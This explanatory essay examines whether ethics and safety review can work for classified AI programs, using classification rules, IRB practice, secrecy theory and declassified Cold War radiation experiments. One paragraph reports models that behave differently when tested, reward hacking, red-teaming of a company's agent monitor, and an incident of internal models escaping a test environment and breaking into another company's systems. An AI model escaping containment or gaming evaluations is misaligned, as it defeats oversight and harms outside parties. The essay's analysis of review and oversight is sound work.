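# Can Ethics and Safety Review Work Inside Classified AI Programs?

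## What review needs and what classification takes away

In an ethics and safety review, people who do not run a project examine it and decide whether it may go ahead and on what terms. Universities and hospitals review experiments on human beings this way, and AI companies have begun to open their most capable systems to similar review. The practice depends on outsiders who can look at the work and talk about what they find. Governments restrict both when they classify information, limiting by law or order who may have it because they judge that its release would harm national security.

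AI work is moving into classified programs. A presidential memo of June 2026 called for deeper partnerships between US national security agencies and AI companies, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Some of the resulting systems will be secret, and it is not obvious that anyone outside the agencies can review them properly.

### Levels, clearances and lists

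American classification rests mostly on presidential orders. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act covers. The order in force is the White House's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009). Under it, officials mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its unauthorized release to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". The information must also concern a listed subject, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, or scientific and technological matters that bear on national security. An AI model built for a spy agency would fall under several of these subjects.

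To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance (a favorable decision on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know". The order defines need to know as "a determination within the executive branch" that the person requires specific information for a lawful government task. A Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle an analyst who works on satellites to read about submarines, and an outside reviewer with the same clearance can't read about either subject until an official agrees that the review requires it.

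Special access programs, which are classified programs open only to a short list of people, are even more restricted. Unless the president authorizes otherwise, only a few senior officials may create one, among them the secretaries of Defense and Energy and the director of national intelligence. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level do not protect it well enough. The Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, supervises the whole classification system, but an agency head can limit its access to the office's director and one other employee, or, for the most sensitive programs, to the director alone.

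Most classified documents get their markings from people who make no new judgment about harm. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, by Lauren Harper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites the last government-wide count, from 2017. That year officials made 58,501 original decisions, in which someone judged for the first time that information needed protection. They also made 49 million derivative decisions, in which someone quoted, summarized or reworked information that was already classified and carried over its marking. The oversight office has published no such totals since, because the agencies' data was too poor to use. Derivative decisions probably matter more to a reviewer. A safety report that quotes a secret test result inherits that result's marking, even though nobody has decided that the safety finding itself needs protection. The classification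 order does tell officials to move a small classified portion into an addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate.

### The rule against hiding mistakes

The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency. Officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently break this rule face penalties ranging from a reprimand to removal. In principle, the rule should protect review, because adverse safety findings tend to embarrass agencies.

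The rule has two weaknesses. First, only "authorized holders", people who already have lawful access to the information, can use its procedure for challenging a classification. Agencies must protect them from retribution, and they can appeal to a panel drawn from several departments. An outsider can request a declassification review, but has to know enough about a document to ask for it. Second, the person classifying a document may have mixed motives. A report that an aircraft's target-recognition model fails in fog is bad news for the program manager and useful to an enemy. The manager can classify it because it would help an enemy, and nobody has to establish whether the manager also wanted to hide the bad news.

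The historical record gives further reason for doubt. In 1995, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) reported on three decades of US government radiation research. It found that presidential orders had limited classification to national security since 1951, but officials continued to keep secrets for public relations reasons. Sometimes they did so without classifying anything, which a ban on improper classification does not prevent. Around the middle of the century, participants in discussions of defense-related biomedical research were told that the information was not classified but that they should still keep it from the press and public.

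### What reviewers do in the open

The most developed form of ethics review is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Its powers come from the Common Rule, a 1991 federal policy that agencies have since revised and that is published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). A board must have at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution and at least one from outside the sciences. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board asks whether the researchers have minimized the risks, whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, whether the choice of subjects is fair, and whether the subjects will give informed consent.

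Unlike an advisory committee, an IRB can refuse to approve a study. It can also require changes, and it can suspend research that departs from its terms or has caused unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials can block a study the board has approved, but they cannot authorize one without the board's approval. The board must keep minutes that record the votes and the disputed points. The Common Rule names the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency as examples of agencies that apply it. The rule has a gap, however, because the head of an agency may waive provisions for particular research if the substitute procedures respect the same ethical principles. Advance public notice normally goes with a waiver, but it is not required where a statute or executive order provides otherwise.

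AI safety review has no equivalent committee, and the developer carries out most of the work. Testers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Others look for behavior such as deception or "reward hacking", in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. Red teams attack the system more freely to find weaknesses. The developer then decides whether to release or use the model and with what safeguards, often under a published policy of "if-then commitments", in which the company applies a given protection if a model reaches a given level of capability. Monitoring and incident reporting follow once the model is in use. Many developers publish their test results in a document called a system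 card.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes most of these practices and finds them immature. There is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, outside assessment of whether companies follow their own policies is limited, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. There has been some progress since. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two pilots in which outside evaluators worked inside a company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. That summer METR and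 Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, but they could not query the model involved. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting such assessments. Even without government secrecy, then, AI review still lacks the powers that IRBs have had for decades.

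### Secret programs and secret reviews

Secrecy can apply to the program under review or to the review itself. In review of a secret program, the system is classified. For example, someone might have to judge whether an intelligence agency's AI system for sorting intercepted messages is safe to rely on. In secret review, the criteria or findings are classified, even though the product may be on open sale. The White House's *Executive Order 14409 Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), for example, set in motion classified benchmarking of commercial models' cyber capabilities.

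If the government tests a commercial model in secret, university researchers can still buy access to it, run their own tests and argue about the results, though they will not know what standard the government applied or how the model performed. They cannot do this when the program itself is secret, because they have no access to the model.

### Five conditions

A review needs five things to make a difference. The reviewer must know that the project exists (notice) and see whatever the judgment requires (access). The people under review must not be able to choose, pay or remove the reviewer at will (independence). The reviewer must be able to stop or change the work (authority). Someone outside must eventually be able to check the review itself (later account).

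The IRB rules supply most of this for human research through outside membership, a veto, and minutes. The terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend for AI companies are similar. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do comparable work, and a company would have to give reasons for refusing a request. The evaluators would keep editorial control of a public report, subject to narrow redactions, and serious concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body. Notice is the condition that reviewers of classified work can least take for granted, but it gets less attention in these schemes, presumably because a company that invites evaluators in has already told them that it builds models.

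In a hypothetical project, an intelligence agency hires an AI company to adapt one of its models to search travel and phone records for people who may belong to an armed group. The company has an outside safety panel, chaired by a university engineer, that examines each major model before release.

The agency sets the project up as a special access program and leaves the panel off the access list. The panel gets no notice of the project, so it keeps reviewing the company's public models and has no reason to ask about another one. If a journalist files a freedom-of-information request, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that any records exist, provided their existence is itself classified.

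Suppose the agency relents and gives the chair a clearance. She learns that the adapted model wrongly flags one person in a hundred, but not how many people it screens, because the agency decides that she does not need the figure for her task. At that error rate, screening ten thousand people produces about a hundred mistakes, which analysts could check by hand, while screening ten million produces about a hundred thousand. No one tells her what happens to people after the model flags them, either. Her clearance has not given her the access she would need to judge harm.

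She is also less independent than she was. The company cannot dismiss her at will, but the agency controls her clearance and can end her work more quietly by finding that she no longer has a need to know. This gives her a reason to stay on good terms with the people whose work she judges.

The panel's charter lets it hold back a release, but the company's lawyers doubt that delivery to a government customer counts as a release. If the program were unclassified, the chair could take a dispute to the company's directors, or resign and tell a newspaper why. Here, most of the directors have no clearance, and her nondisclosure agreement bars her from talking to the press. She can write a memo recommending a halt, but the program manager can reply that operational facts she isn't allowed to see outweigh her concern, and continue the work.

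Her memo quotes classified results, so it is classified too, perhaps for ten years, perhaps for twenty-five or more. By the time outsiders can read it, the company may have deleted the model and the test logs, and it will be hard to tell whether she was right. ACHRE found this problem in the radiation records. When national security was the reason for secrecy, officials often took too little care to create and keep records that the people affected could later use to learn what the tests had done to their health.

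The classification order did not require the agency to act this way. Its officials could have listed the panel, shared the figures and written the memo with a classified addendum. But the order leaves most of these choices to them, and people outside the program cannot see what they chose.

### Research subjects and everyone else

Much of the evidence about review in secret comes from experiments on human beings, and it needs adjustment before it applies to AI. An IRB protects "human subjects", which the Common Rule defines as living individuals whom a researcher studies through direct contact or identifiable private information. The board can require the researcher to ask those individuals for consent. AI review is concerned with users, bystanders and the public. For example, if a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, nobody could have asked the patients for consent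 beforehand.

The Common Rule goes further and excludes the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge from the risks that boards weigh. A board could follow its rules correctly and approve a study in which volunteers help train the invented project's model without asking what the agency meant to do with it, which would be an AI safety reviewer's main question.

Research subjects are also witnesses to what was done to them. A patient who received an injection knows at least that she was in the hospital, and she or her family can ask for the file years later. A traveler whom a secret model wrongly flags may notice only more delays at the border. If classification excludes outside reviewers from an AI program, there may be no one else in a position to complain.

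AI is easier to review in other respects. A second team can rerun a preserved model to check the first team's findings, whereas nobody can repeat a harmful exposure to check whether a committee was right to approve it. But models and their uses change after approval, so Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment, with public reports at least every quarter. The Common Rule usually requires review at least once a year for studies that need continuing review by the full board.

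## Theoretical arguments for and against review in secret

The argument against secret review is that a review corrects errors only if someone who does not share the program's interests can contest its claims. Secrecy lets the people who run the program choose who may contest them, so secret review tends to end in approval. Each step of this argument is partly true, and the qualifications suggest which kinds of secret review might work.

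### Whether correction needs an opponent

Engineers catch many of their own mistakes without outside review. The legal scholar David Pozen notes in *Deep Secrecy* (2010) that intelligence agencies have also formed "red teams" and "B Teams" from their own staff to attack the prevailing view. Insiders are worse at catching errors that suit them, such as a low estimate of harm on which their budget depends. Pozen expects problems even when the people keeping a secret are perfectly virtuous, because members of a small, closed group may argue less, overlook important facts and reinforce the biases they already share.

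But the critic can come from inside the government. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few White House officials. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers would probably change the outcome. The lawyers also serve the president, but their main duty is to enforce the law, which prohibits such killings. They would probably object, and if they couldn't stop the plot themselves, they could take the objection to other officials. To catch errors that a program has reason to overlook, a review still needs someone whose duties do not depend on the program's success.

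### How secrecy selects the critics

The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) that the public cannot judge the harm from releasing information without seeing it, so democracies leave that judgment to the executive. But the executive is also the body they want to check, and Sagar compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Because officials control the security agencies from day to day, they can also limit what overseers see, and he expects a committee of likely critics to learn less than a committee of allies. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee first heard from the news media that President George W. Bush had authorized warrantless wiretapping.

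The people running a program can get this effect without packing a panel with loyalists. Suppose ten people are qualified to review a flawed project and three of them would object to it. A panel of three drawn at random has a 71 percent chance of including at least one objector. If the people running the program decide that two of the objectors have no need to know, and the panel is drawn at random from the other eight, the chance falls to 38 percent.

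Legislatures can take some of this choice away. American law requires the president to report covert actions to congressional leaders, and a special court reviews foreign intelligence surveillance before it starts. Sagar grants that legislatures and courts in Germany, Norway and Canada have more access to secret intelligence than American ones, but he argues that such arrangements only move the danger of abuse to the overseers. Members of a secret committee who lose a vote cannot go to the public, as members of an ordinary committee can, so a majority from the governing party can protect the government, and a majority from the opposition can misuse what it learns. This objection is weaker for a technical panel, since engineers have no election to win, but they too would be unable to appeal to anyone outside.

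### From selection to approval

Even if programs choose their critics, a high approval rate does not prove that the critics are weak. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved nearly all the surveillance orders the executive requested, and many commentators call it a rubber stamp. Pozen replies that the court makes officials modify some requests before it approves them. Having to face the court also pushes agencies to justify their plans and concentrate on the most important targets. Outsiders cannot tell how much difference the court makes without seeing the withdrawn and amended requests, which are secret.

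The direction of the bias also depends on who controls access. An agency head who wanted to end a rival's project could use that control to pick a hostile panel. Approval is more likely when the agency that wants the system also decides who may examine it, as in the hypothetical travel-records project.

### When secrecy can be justified

None of this makes secrecy wrong in itself. The philosopher Sissela Bok, author of *Secrets* (1982), defined keeping a secret as intentionally preventing someone from getting information about it or evidence of it. Lee, in *Bok*, quotes this definition along with her view that secrets, unlike lies, do not always need a justification. Kirkus Reviews quotes her view that secrecy "both protects and thwarts moral perception, reasoning, and choice". She also thought that secret practices tend to spread and invite abuse. She accepted that states and armies will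 keep some secrets. According to the review *To Tell Or Not to Tell*, she wanted constant public discussion of which types of information they may withhold.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) argues in *Democratic Secrecy* that officials can't be accountable for what nobody knows, yet citizens may want policies that would fail if they were public. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, finds two justifications for secrecy in Thompson's essay. One is that the secrecy is necessary. The other is that the policy of keeping the secret is itself public, which Thompson calls "second-order publicity". For example, everyone may know that the government uses undercover agents and classifies their names. In a 1996 book, Thompson and Amy Gutmann required that only the details of a policy be secret, that citizens know about the secrecy and can decide on the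 policy in advance, and that they can review the details after officials carry out the policy.

By this standard, a legislature could openly debate whether the government may test AI models in secret, what it should test for, and how long it may keep the results secret. Officials could then withhold a particular result without consulting the public.

Necessity is a weaker basis for secrecy. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Dorota Mokrosinska returns to this justification and argues that if officials may override accountability once a threat is grave enough, each unforeseen threat gives them a reason to move the threshold, until it no longer limits anything. She concludes that necessity cannot authorize secrecy in advance. At most, citizens may look back on a secret measure and find no reason to regret it. They can do that only if they eventually learn what happened,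 so by her argument any defense of secret review requires officials to account for it later.

Sagar doubts that open debate about secrecy constrains officials much. Giving reasons for a secret can reveal part of it, and the executive decides how much it can safely say, so citizens may hear only generalities. An announcement that the government tests AI "as appropriate", for instance, would add nothing to the public's knowledge of the testing. For decades, American officials cited national security when refusing to release even the most general information about the intelligence budget.

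### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen's distinction between shallow and deep secrets helps to identify the worst cases. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that officials are withholding something and can roughly estimate what it is. It is deep if a small group of similar officials conceals its existence, so that outsiders cannot learn about it, check it or influence it. Most secrets fall between the two, and Pozen places them by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. Telling the public about a policy the day after it has taken effect does little to make the secret shallower, because the public can no longer influence the decision.

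Knowing that the government keeps secrets does not give the public effective notice of a particular secret program. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was hiding military plans, but Pozen argues that they had no effective notice of radiation experiments on human subjects, because nothing they knew had prepared them to expect any. Similarly, a public statement that an agency "uses AI" would not alert anyone to a model that selects people for surveillance.

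People cannot file a declassification request, a freedom-of-information request or a lawsuit over a program they don't suspect exists. But making a secret shallow may not stop wrongdoing. Condon, writing on secrecy and illegality, points to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government conduct.

### What the case for secrecy covers

Some findings would help attackers. If testers discover a sequence of instructions that makes a model write working attack software, publishing the sequence gives everyone the attack. This justifies withholding the method and, until a fix is in place, any finding detailed enough to lead someone to it. Officials sometimes also argue that an adversary could combine individually harmless details to learn something damaging. Pozen accepts that this can happen, but he sees no natural limit to the argument, and the same secrecy prevents citizens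 and allies from combining details in ways that would improve the policy. The argument can justify hiding a review's existence only when disclosing it would expose another secret, such as that an agency has a certain model.

Cleared reviewers can also see more than the public ever will. For a classified system, the realistic alternative to closed review may be no review. Pozen recommends sharing information as widely as secrecy allows, with the public if possible, otherwise with Congress or the courts, then with other agencies, and failing that with more people inside the agency. This reasoning justifies keeping evidence secret while qualified people examine it, but not withholding a verdict that reviewers can state without revealing the evidence. Sagar argues that closed oversight may sometimes work well, but citizens will not know when it does and so have no rational basis for trusting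 it.

Another argument for secrecy is that it encourages candor. When the British government refused to release Cabinet minutes on military action in Iraq, the Attorney General argued that ministers must be able to challenge each other in private. Similarly, an engineer may admit a flaw to a reviewer who will not publish the conversation. Pozen answers that candor requires only that the content of the discussion stay secret. For example, everyone knows that US Supreme Court justices confer in private. Candor therefore justifies withholding who said what, but not the existence of the review or its conclusions. *Secret Government*, a book on the drawbacks of publicity, argues that legislators should deliberate behind closed doors, but only if the participants are selected in a particular way and there is outside accountability, which are the safeguards that secrecy makes hardest to keep.

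### Sorting one finding

Different parts of a single evaluation need different treatment. The legal scholar Geoffrey Stone (2018) observes that the value of secret information to public debate varies widely, and so do officials' motives for withholding it. Critics and officials can judge each part of an evaluation by how much harm its release would do and how much it would help outside critics.

Suppose a government team tests a commercial model before release and finds that it can help people of modest skill break into the control system of a water utility. Of 100 testers without the model, 10 succeed. Of 100 testers with it, 18 do. The team's criterion is that a model needs new safeguards if it raises the success rate by half or more, so this model needs them. The company then adds a filter that blocks the relevant requests. A reasonable sorting might look like this:

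| Part | Harm from release | Value to outside critics | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the test took place | Low | High: they can ask for the rest | Publish at once |
| Criterion | Low, unless it includes the test tasks | High: they can dispute where the line is | Publish the threshold, withhold the tasks |
| Verdict | Moderate until the fix works, then low | High: they can ask what the company did about it | Publish after the fix or by a fixed date |
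| Method | High | High for specialists, lower for others | Give to cleared specialists who can repeat the test |
| Remedy | Low in outline, high in technical detail | High: they can ask whether it is adequate | Publish the type of safeguard and who checked it |

If the team had required safeguards only when a model doubled the success rate, the same model would have passed. Critics told only that it had passed would not know that the result depended on the team's choice of criterion.

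It is harder to decide when to publish the verdict. If the model is already on sale, announcing the danger tells attackers which product to try, so a short delay for repairs makes sense, but an open-ended delay would also spare the company and the testers embarrassment. If anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, a complete fix might never come, and water utilities need the warning to protect themselves. Sagar quotes Jeremy Bentham's general rule that the harm from publicity eventually ends but its benefits do not, though Bentham thought that defense and foreign relations hardly allowed a time limit on secrecy.

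For a classified model, the table's entries change, starting with the first row, because announcing the test may reveal that the model exists. An agency could still publish how many systems it reviewed and how many it rejected or changed. Pozen similarly proposes that departments keep a register, open at least to other officials, of the types of documents or plans they produce.

### Predictions for the historical record

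Counting past failures cannot settle the argument. Pozen points out that researchers can study deep secrets only after they come to light, and cannot know how these compare with those still hidden. Successful closed reviews may also stay hidden. Comparing programs whose records are now open is more useful.

If the case against secret review is right, failure should be worst where even the rules are secret. Researchers can't follow a rule they haven't been told about, and the subjects of their experiments can't invoke it. *Secret Law* (2018) puts "No Secrets About the Scope of Secret Law" first among its principles for reform. The consent policy that the Pentagon adopted in secret in 1953 can be used to test this prediction, and the framework for testing AI models that the US government withheld in 2026 may eventually be used the same way. Pozen argues that secret rules are seldom very deep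 secrets because they have to reach the people who apply them, which is a reason to doubt the prediction. Evidence that those people knew and followed secret rules as well as they did public ones would count against the prediction.

If the argument is right, reviewers with different duties should also have stopped or changed more projects than reviewers the program chose from its own ranks. If the two groups did equally well, independence matters less than the argument implies.

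The argument that secrecy improves review by making reviewers more candid can also fail. If it is right, closed minutes should contain franker objections than public reports do, and some of those objections should have changed the work. If reviewers objected frankly and the projects did not change, that would suggest that they could speak freely but had too little authority.

Finally, if closed review works, reviewers should usually have found serious failures before victims, journalists or leakers did. Sagar believes that, in practice, democracies depend on leaks to expose abuses of secrecy. Pozen suspects that deep secrets are especially likely to leak, because an official who objects has so few people to tell. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, exposed the Bush administration's surveillance program by calling the *New York Times*.

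## What declassified records show about Cold War radiation research

Declassified files on American radiation research allow a partial test of these predictions. Most of what historians know about it comes from ACHRE, which President Bill Clinton appointed in January 1994 after news reports about past experiments. Its fourteen members were private citizens. Thirteen were experts in fields such as bioethics, radiation biology, history and law, and one represented the general public. Clinton asked them to investigate the years from 1944, when scientists planned the first known experiment of interest, to 1974, when the Department of Health, Education and Welfare adopted regulations for research on human subjects.

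The members had unusually good access because Clinton ordered the agencies to hand over any relevant document, secret or not. ACHRE's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* describes a search through hundreds of thousands of documents, some of them declassified at the committee's request, and testimony from more than 200 witnesses. The committee identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored experiments. For the great majority, it found only fragmentary information and usually could not tell who the subjects were or how much radiation they had received. According to its interim report, ACHRE also lacked information on consent and subject selection for most experiments. It therefore studied cases from eight categories of research and did not try to calculate how often reviews had failed.

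ACHRE judged past conduct by basic ethical principles, by the agencies' own policies at the time, and by the professional ethics that doctors then widely accepted. Some of the agency policies had been secret, so once the files were opened, the committee could hold officials to rules that their research subjects had never been able to read. It blamed officials and investigators more for failing to protect people in research that could not benefit them medically than in research where there was reason to expect a medical benefit.

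### The plutonium injections

During the Second World War, workers on the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the atomic bomb, handled plutonium before anyone knew how the human body retained and excreted it. To find out, doctors injected it into 18 hospital patients between 1945 and 1947. The Nuclear Museum's *Health and Environment* counts 30 people at four hospitals, including those given other radioactive elements. Doctors in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, injected one of the patients, a Black man named Ebb Cade, in April 1945 without his consent.

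The first 17 plutonium injections offered the patients no prospect of treatment, and none came with the written evidence of consent that the government later required. One of the Chicago doctors said in 1974 that patients there had given some form of oral consent. That consent was probably not well informed, because plutonium's name was classified and the project called it "product", among other code words. According to the Nuclear Museum, many of the physicians did not know exactly what they were injecting. A doctor at the bedside would normally be the first to question a dangerous procedure, but these doctors did not know enough to do so.

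J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, knew what the experiments involved. In 1944 he wrote that he did not want them done at Los Alamos, but there is also evidence that he approved shipments of plutonium and uranium for medical research. His letter may have kept the injections out of his own laboratory, but they still took place elsewhere in the Manhattan Project.

### A consent rule that kept experiments secret

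The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the nuclear program on January 1, 1947. Its leaders reacted strongly when they learned of the injections. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* traces the handling of one report on plutonium in two Chicago patients. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, formerly the Manhattan Project's deputy medical director, recommended releasing it because it disclosed nothing that the current declassification guide protected. An AEC declassification officer disagreed in February. The officer thought it unlikely that the doctors had acted without consent, but noted that the report did not mention it and warned that the report's "coldly scientific manner" would make a poor impression on the public. The officer also warned that without the necessary legal documents, the experimenters and the government risked a "devastating lawsuit". The head of the AEC's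 Medical Division also opposed release, mainly on medical-legal grounds, and the AEC reclassified the report at the end of March.

On April 17 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC made this a general policy. He ordered officials to withhold any document that referred to human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify documents on such work Secret. In the memo, which the blogger Valtin (2012) transcribed, Haywood also ordered them to upgrade three reports to Secret and noted that the AEC's general manager had prohibited further work in the field. The public did not see the memo until ACHRE released it 47 years later, according to Deseret News' *fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994).

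The general manager, Carroll Wilson, set terms for new research the same month. AEC contractors could experiment on patients only if the procedure might help them and at least two doctors certified in writing that the patient had understood the explanation and agreed. In a second letter, in November, he required a reasonable hope of benefit and "informed consent in writing". These rules were strict for their time, but ACHRE found that the AEC had evidently distributed them to few of its own researchers.

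Consent also became a test for declassification. In June 1947, officials asked the AEC's Medical Board of Review when they could release secret experiments, and the board secretly made "informed consent" one of the criteria. Officials evidently used this criterion afterward to keep some experiments without documented consent secret, so the patients with the best grounds for complaint were the least likely to learn what had happened to them.

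Some scientists objected to the secrecy. In July the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory told the AEC that the directors of the laboratory's biology and health divisions saw no danger to the national interest in releasing the plutonium reports. The AEC refused, saying that doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment. In public, its officials said that secrecy should be limited to matters of national security.

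The notes to ACHRE's chapter on secrecy show that concerns about publicity and claims against the AEC also shaped its review of medical documents. In September 1947 Albert Holland, the AEC's acting medical adviser, proposed that these documents should count as unclassified only if, among other things, they would not cause "mass hysteria" or adverse claims against the commission. Public relations and insurance staff vetted medical reports until at least April 1949. In one case the insurance branch worried that a paper "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of former employees", though it could not say that publication would do the AEC unjustified harm.

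These officials may not have thought they were misusing secrecy. Classification guidelines at the time protected the government's "prestige" as well as national security, and ACHRE accepts that some officials may have seen damage to public opinion as a danger to security in itself.

The episode offers some support for closed review. People inside a secret program recognized a serious wrong and wrote rules against it without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. Their notes are also frank, as defenders of closed discussion would expect. But much of that frankness served to justify concealment, and outsiders could not check whether the new rules worked. An eighteenth patient received plutonium that summer, after Haywood's memo had announced the ban.

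Officials kept the injections secret for decades. In 1950 Wright Langham of Los Alamos and doctors in Rochester, New York, began writing a full report on the results. The AEC classified it as Confidential and limited its circulation. Its data became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not obtain the report until 1971, when the AEC downgraded it at the urging of the scientist Patricia Durbin. Even then, officials were unlikely to release it unless someone asked. A congressional report described the injections in 1986, but most Americans first heard of them in late 1993, 48 years after doctors injected Ebb Cade.

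### A Top Secret rule on consent

Defense Secretary Charles E. Wilson signed the Pentagon's secret consent policy on February 26, 1953. It drew on the Nuremberg Code, the principles for human experiments that American judges had set out in 1947 at the trial of German doctors. The first principle was voluntary consent. The policy let the Army, Navy and Air Force use human subjects in research on defenses against atomic, biological and chemical weapons. It banned experiments on prisoners of war and required the scientist in charge to be ready to stop if continuing was likely to injure, disable or kill a subject (*Wilson Memorandum*).

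The memorandum, as reprinted by the National Academies, also set up a form of review. Before an experiment could start, the secretary of the relevant service had to approve both the experiment and the person in charge of it in writing, then inform the secretary of defense. The service secretary could refuse, but he had little independence because he also ran the service that wanted the research. No one from outside the department had to take part in the review.

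Copies went to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Research and Development Board, and each service was responsible for its own compliance. In June 1953 the Army issued guidelines that required its secretary to approve all projects but did not specify which types of experiment needed this approval. A later report, quoted in the National Academies' *Veterans at Risk* (1993), called this a "loophole" that permitted "selective compliance".

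ACHRE found that the discussions behind the memorandum had been secret too. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) summary of the committee's work, agencies often did not publish their consent guidelines or get them to the experimenters who needed them. The reference article *Military Personnel as Research Subjects* gives a harsher account, in which military and civilian researchers increasingly experimented on people with little regard for the Nuremberg Code or the 1953 rules.

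The memorandum remained Top Secret until August 1975. For 22 years, soldiers could not invoke it and journalists could not ask whether the Army was following it, which supports the prediction that secret rules fail worst. Still, an open order with the same loophole would also have let researchers choose which experiments to submit, though critics might have noticed.

ACHRE also found evidence of consent rules and practices in research with healthy subjects, who would have included most military volunteers, but little in research with sick patients. This difference had little to do with classification, so a subject's health may have mattered as much as whether the rule was public.

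### Open research with a review committee

While the AEC was hiding the plutonium reports, it was advertising another kind of human research. Its reactors produced radioisotopes, radioactive forms of elements that doctors could use to treat cancer or, in small "tracer" amounts, to follow a substance through the body. According to ACHRE's history of the period, the government had publicized the program since 1946, and about half of the first 200 or so requests it approved were for use in humans. Most of the several thousand experiments about which little information survives were part of this program.

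According to ACHRE's *The AEC Assumes Responsibility for Radioisotope Distribution*, a hospital or university applying for radioisotopes first needed approval from its own isotope committee. The application then went to the AEC's Subcommittee on Human Applications, which had four members by 1948 and did most of its work by mail.

In one of these exchanges, a single objector changed a project. Researchers wanted to measure blood volume in children with radioactive phosphorus, at doses of up to 1 microcurie (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram of body weight. Three members approved, and the AEC allocated the material. The fourth member replied late and reopened the question. After reconsidering, three of the four decided to reject the application, ask the applicant why the study had to use children, and request that the dose stay below half a microcurie per kilogram.

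The AEC could also punish researchers who avoided review, because it controlled the supply of isotopes. A company called Tracerlab used radioactive iodine in a human study without proper review. No one was hurt, but the AEC threatened to stop all shipments to the company if it did so again, which would have put it out of business. Tracerlab's president told employees he would dismiss anyone who repeated the violation.

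Two of the reviewers had also been involved in the secret work. Joseph Hamilton had written up one of the California plutonium injections, and Albert Holland was the adviser who had worried about mass hysteria. Both had joined the subcommittee by March 1948. This suggests that the procedure mattered, not just the character of the people in it. But ACHRE recovered only fragments of the subcommittee's correspondence, so it is hard to know what either man contributed.

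The AEC was slower to apply the system to its own laboratories. At first, the laboratories' isotope request form had no question about human use. In 1949 the head of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine directed the laboratories to submit human studies to the subcommittee, and an official acknowledged that they had not done so consistently. The laboratories did not switch to the form used by outside applicants until 1950.

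Open review worked much better for risk than for consent. The AEC does not seem to have told isotope applicants about Carroll Wilson's consent rules, though it could easily have put them in its published guidance. The subcommittee did require consent when doctors gave unusually large doses to dying patients. Under that policy, the AEC allowed researchers at the Fernald School, a Massachusetts institution for children with intellectual disabilities, to give a dying ten-year-old boy fifty times as much radioactive calcium as it allowed for other subjects. A letter to parents about the study had not mentioned radioactive tracers, and the researchers treated a parent's silence as approval.

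Later rules on consent were uneven. A 1956 guide limited experiments on healthy people to volunteers who had been told the study's purpose and the effects of radiation, but it no longer mentioned consent from dying patients. By 1965, applicants had to confirm that they would get consent unless doing so was not feasible or, in the investigator's professional judgment, was against the subject's interests.

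ACHRE concluded that the government and its researchers had largely succeeded in limiting risk, particularly with isotopes. Most of the tracer studies it identified involved adults and were unlikely to have caused physical harm. But some studies of children raised the lifetime risk of thyroid cancer by an amount that would be unacceptable today.

### The Cincinnati study

Openness did not prevent one of the period's most disturbing projects. At the University of Cincinnati, doctors led by Eugene Saenger exposed cancer patients to whole-body radiation, a treatment of debatable medical value, and the Defense Department used the patients to study what radiation might do to soldiers. ACHRE describes the work as highly publicized and the last in a series of projects in which the government sought military data from patients undergoing this treatment.

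*Inside The U.S. Government's Secret 30-Year Radiation Experiment On Its Citizens*, a popular account from All That's Interesting, puts the number of patients at 88 between 1960 and 1971 and says that Saenger chose them from poor, mostly nonwhite groups and did not obtain informed consent. The article is not a strong source for what doctors told each patient, but ACHRE's account clearly shows the broader problem. Doctors were combining treatment with research for another purpose, and a patient might not be able to tell which one determined the dose.

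The Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records* (1997) lists several scientific and ethical reviews of Saenger's project, and the American College of Radiology cleared him of unethical conduct. But in the earlier years of whole-body irradiation research, the government did not require anyone to review the risks beforehand. The isotope subcommittee could refuse to send material to a hospital, but hospitals with their own radiation source did not need it.

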